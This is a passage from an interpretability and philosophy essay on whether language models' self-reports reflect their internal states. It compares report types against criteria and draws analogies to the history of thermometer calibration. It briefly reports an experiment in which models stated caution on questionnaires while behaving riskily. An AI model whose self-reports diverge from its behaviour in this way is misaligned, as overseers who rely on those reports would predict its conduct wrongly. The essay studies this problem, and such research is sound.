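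A useful report should be more accurate than the guess of someone who has read only the text. Verbalizers did not meet this standard when they named a country's currency, because a model that saw only the text did at least as well. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that models base their self-reports on public text that would equally support claims about another system, and concludes that the models don't introspect. For questions about content, the problem is that the researcher could read the text herself. In *Don't Ask*, models' ratings of themselves were associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). Lederman and Mahowald cite a more encouraging result from Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on that behaviour did.

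If a report varies with context, the variation should follow a known rule that a researcher can reverse. Parducci's theory nearly provides such a rule for people's ratings, since someone who knows the comparison set and the weight given to range can work back from the rating to the stimulus. No such rule could recover the injected concept from Qwen's usual wrong guess, "apple", because Qwen gave that answer for many different concepts.

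The report should also match the state's other effects in the model. Kocielnik and colleagues made models report caution on questionnaires while taking more risks, so anyone who relied on those answers would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The table applies these criteria to the main types of report from language models. "Mixed" means results differ between experiments, models or kinds of content, and "untested" means researchers don't seem to have tested the point directly.

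| Criterion | Free naming | Numeric rating | Forced choice | Comparison | Verbalizer description | Averaged lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends causally on the state | Passed | Passed | Passed | Untested | Passed | Passed |
| Stays the same when only the context changes | Failed | Untested | Failed | Untested | Mixed | Passed |
| Follows this content and not others | Mixed | Failed | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |
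| Asking leaves the state unaltered | Untested | Failed | Untested | Untested | Passed | Passed |
| Beats a reader of the text | Passed | Untested | Passed | Untested | Mixed | Passed |
| Context effects follow a reversible rule | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Agrees with the state's other uses | Mixed | Failed | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |

Some of these entries are debatable. Szeider's ratings changed after the soothing tool was used, but the state may have changed too, so I count the stability of ratings as untested. Free naming fails the stability test because putting the word "bread" in the conversation made models much better at naming an injected bread vector, although the total activations also differed. Free naming and forced choice beat a reader of the text only in injection experiments, where the text does not reveal the injected concept.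 They may not do so for states that arise from the conversation itself. The verbalizer and the lens leave the state unaltered because researchers apply them to a saved activation. Both also pass the causal dependence test automatically, because they take the activation as their input.

### Why a steady answer isn't enough

The averaged lens uses one fixed table of sensitivities, so it passes the stability test automatically, and passing doesn't show that its readings are accurate. Some activation oracles are nearly as stable only because they answer "No" to almost every question.

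In the temperature example, a model that always answered "pleasant" would be stable but provide no information about the state. A model that reports *r* = (*s* − *m*)/*d*, the temperature relative to the average and spread of the towns on the list, fails the stability test. But its report is still evidence of the temperature, and someone who knows the list can calculate the temperature from it.

A relative report can be accurate, since 30 degrees can be "warm" in a list of lower temperatures and "cool" in a list of higher ones. Researchers therefore need to vary the context and the state one at a time. A good report should respond strongly to the state, and researchers should be able to correct for any effect of the context.

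Comparisons might reduce the need for correction. If a model judges two temperatures against the same towns, the difference between its relative values is

$$r_1 - r_2 = \frac{s_1 - m}{d} - \frac{s_2 - m}{d} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{d}.$$

The average *m* cancels in the comparison, so the warmer state always gets the higher value as long as *d* is positive. Among the cold towns, with an average of 10 and a spread of 10, 30 degrees scores +2 and 20 degrees scores +1. Among the deserts, with an average of 40 and a spread of 5, the scores are −2 and −4. The answer to "which is warmer?" would be the same in both groups, even though the adjectives would change.

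A model's comparison of two of its own states can be trusted only if it judges both by the same standard. In Armstrong and Marks's experiment, the comparison set affected even which of two lines people judged longer. The illusion experiments asked models to compare lines in a picture, not two of their own states. A direct test would be to inject the same vector at two strengths and ask the model which injection was stronger.

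### What sets a feature off and what it does

Before researchers can compare a report with what a state does, they have to find out what it does. Descriptions of features are usually based on the inputs that activate them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares these with descriptions based on a feature's effects, meaning the words it makes the model more likely to write. One feature responded mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promoted words about war. Researchers need both descriptions to see that the feature promotes war in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

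To test the descriptions, researchers amplified a feature and asked a language model to pick out the resulting text from three sets, two of which came from amplifying other features. A random guess would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2, descriptions based on inputs led to the right set 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for two kinds based on effects. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best, on this test and on predicting which inputs would activate the feature.

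Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand. For 13% of the features, the descriptions had no clear relation, even though both had passed the tests. A description can therefore be right about what activates a feature and leave out what the feature does. This matters for self-reports because researchers sometimes grade them against descriptions based only on inputs, as Li, Guo and colleagues did when Llama explained its own features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes forming a representation from using it, and points out that a probe alone can't show that a model uses a representation.

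Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three tests for whether a model's activations represent a property. The first is whether the activations contain information about the property, which researchers can check by training a probe to read it. The other two require changing the activations.

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by removing it and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a state represents the subject as singular, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch to "was" might also hurt the model's performance, but it wouldn't show that the state represented singular or plural.

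Harding's last test is for misrepresentation. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. This helps with the disjunction problem because it gives researchers a reason to call one of the state's responses a mistake.

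Each change has to leave the other information in the activation roughly as it was, which researchers can check with probes for other properties. This is hard to do because one activation can carry information about many properties. If they can't change either of two properties without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

Yetman and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) both treat the misrepresentation test as unnecessary. Yetman also objects that these tests establish representation only relative to a task, which makes the results less general. Considering one task at a time is still useful for judging self-reports. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", the edited state guided the model's answers about the language but not its continuation of the passage. A report that is right relative to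 one of these tasks could be wrong relative to the other.

### Choosing a report without already knowing the content

An objection to all these checks is that a researcher has to compare reports with the content of the state to find out which type to trust. She must then know the content by some other means, so the report doesn't settle it.

A researcher can test a type of report on states whose content she knows, much as people check a thermometer against known temperatures, but the results may not carry over to states whose content she doesn't know. For example, swapping concepts on the averaged lens usually worked for countries but never for number words, so success with countries would have been a poor guide to number words. This test also assumes that she knows the content of some states to begin with.

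Early heat researchers were in a worse position, because nobody knew the true temperature of anything. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, lists readings from three thermometers marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

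A thermometer of this kind is accurate between the two marks only if its liquid expands evenly with temperature. Checking that requires measuring the temperature at each point with a thermometer that is already accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

Mixing water to fill in a temperature scale relies on an assumption that is hard to check without a thermometer. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* describes how 99 parts of freezing water and one part of boiling water should come to 1 degree, with other proportions giving the rest of the scale. This assumes that every degree takes the same amount of heat, which isn't exactly true. The freezing and boiling marks also need support because, as the NYU notes stress, someone has to establish that water always boils at the same temperature.

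One could also resolve the disagreement among the three thermometers by saying that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature. Similarly, one could say that ratings measure one sort of content and forced choices another. Neither kind of report could then be wrong, but there would be little reason to use them to learn about anything else.

People gradually came to trust thermoscopes, instruments that show rises and falls in temperature without numbers, because the readings mostly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold. They then used thermoscopes to correct that sense. In an example of Chang's that appears in NYU's study questions, someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm basin. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading, and we trust the reading. Chang calls this process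 epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct the starting point.

Some tests of thermometers don't require knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault reasoned that two thermometers of a reliable type should agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them to different densities. Comparing separately trained verbalizers would be a similar test. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, since they could share the same error, but disagreement would show that at least one was wrong.

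Agreement means more when the methods have different weaknesses. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang argues that each alternative was as poorly established as Wedgwood's method, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. If a probe, a forced choice and the effects of steering all indicated the same content, their agreement would also be hard to explain as coincidence. It would be much less surprising if the same model had written the training descriptions and graded the answers.

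*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2022) argues that successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of stable points, because the world limits which procedures can succeed. This is a reply to a sceptic who could say that mutual correction produces only a consistent set of measurements, which may have nothing to do with the world. Limited knowledge is enough to meet the circularity objection, which assumed that a method is useless unless someone can justify it completely in advance.

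Martorell and Bianchi went through one round of this process. They first trusted models' ratings because the ratings followed the probes. In *Don't Ask*, they tested the probes separately by steering models in opposite directions and asking another language model which reply sounded, for example, happier or more interested. Its choice matched the steering 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. This gave them better reason to trust the probes, so they concluded that the ratings were at fault. The other model's judgment served as a starting standard, as people's sense of warmth once did for thermoscopes, and it may also need correcting. The probes might be measuring the emotion that a reply expresses rather than a separate internal state.

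### Whether the same method works for introspection

Philosophers have had a similar debate about people's reports of their own experience. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, accepts some of the sceptics' arguments but holds that we can identify conditions in which introspective judgments tend to be reliable. Everyday tasks are a good place to look for these conditions. Someone focusing binoculars turns the wheel until the view looks sharp, and can then read a sign that was illegible before. If she had judged the sharpness poorly, she would have stopped at the wrong point.

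One could test a language model's reports of uncertainty by letting it look up an answer whenever it reports being unsure. If most of its lookups were for questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the reports would be useful in those conditions. A reader given only the text would have to try the same task for comparison, because a hard question may be easy to recognise from its wording.

Spener (2021), in *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, also distinguishes introspective access from introspective method. The distinction is useful here because the steering results suggest that models have some access to the states the probes measure, but asking for a single-digit rating may be a bad method of using it. A different question might get better answers from the same access.

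Elizabeth Irvine is much more doubtful that anyone can calibrate measures of consciousness. Researchers can find out whether a person consciously saw a faint shape by asking her or by testing whether she guesses the shape better than chance. The two methods can disagree, and without an independent measure of consciousness it is hard to say which needs correcting.

*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) discusses two worries about correcting introspective reports. One is roughly that other measures lack the authority to correct introspection, because introspection is our primary evidence about consciousness. The other is that any choice of which measure to correct would be arbitrary. The paper's answer is to look for regularities in nature that best explain the results, use them to improve the measures, and repeat.

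Both worries matter less when the question is what a model's state represents, because researchers have evidence about that content besides self-reports. They can study what information the state carries and how later layers use it, and they can alter the state and observe the effects. The worries would apply fully if the question were whether a model felt happy.

### Whether reporting helps make the content what it is

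The circularity objection assumes that a state has its content before anyone asks about it. Someone who thinks that reports help constitute content can reject that assumption. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. What a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it.
2. Reporting is one way in which the system uses the state.
3. So what a state represents depends partly on how the system reports it.

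Many philosophers accept something like the first step, and the second is especially plausible for language models. A lizard uses its sense of temperature to find shade or sun and never has to describe the temperature. But nearly everything a language model does with a temperature state involves producing text, so there is no sharp line between reporting that a town is at 30 degrees and recommending a light shirt there.

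Holism about meaning provides some further support. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defines holism as the view that expressions mean what they do partly because of their relations to other expressions. Grindrod argues that language models are holistic in this sense because they represent a word largely by how close it is to other words. If something similar is true of the temperature state, its connections to "hot" and "30 degrees" partly determine what it represents, and the model draws on those connections when it reports.

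The strongest case rests on the idea that a system's internal states have whatever contents make the best overall sense of the system. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes alone can't identify those contents. For example, a model might believe a claim or only accept it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Acceptance can change with the stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence. A probe for truth would probably give the same reading in both cases, so researchers have to see how the model behaves when the stakes and the evidence change.

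Self-reports are part of that behaviour, so an interpretation that ignores them leaves out evidence. Suppose everything else a model does fits both "30 degrees" and "hotter than the rest". If the model also answers "30 degrees" whichever towns are on the list, the interpretation that makes those answers true is better. According to the constitutive view, no deeper fact could then make that interpretation wrong, so the reports help determine the content as well as providing evidence of it.

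A report may help determine a state's content and still be false, because the state's other uses outweigh it, just as a voter helps to decide an election and can still be wrong about who won.

However, reporting may be a very minor use of an internal state. When Gurnee and colleagues edited the line length on the lens, the model's answer changed but its line breaks didn't. Whatever controls the line breaks seems not to use the state that the model reports. A reporting circuit can't help give a state its content if it has no connection to that state.

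A question can also produce the state that the answer describes. Numbers for the line length appeared on the lens only after the researchers asked for one, and rating questions moved models well away from the states they were in during ordinary conversation. The answer might help determine what the new state represents, but a researcher usually wants to know about the earlier one. A defender of self-reports could appeal to what the model would have said if asked, but it is unclear why that answer should count as a use of the state that existed without the question, since asking would have changed the state.

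The constitutive view also provides no rule for counting uses. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model's answers to four questions followed the edit, but its continuation of the passage and its detection of French sentences didn't. The count favors French by four to two if each answer is a separate use, but Spanish by two to one if the answers together are a single use. The case for letting reports determine content is strongest when the other uses are tied, but to check for a tie, researchers would have to run the same tests of use that they would need if reports were only evidence.
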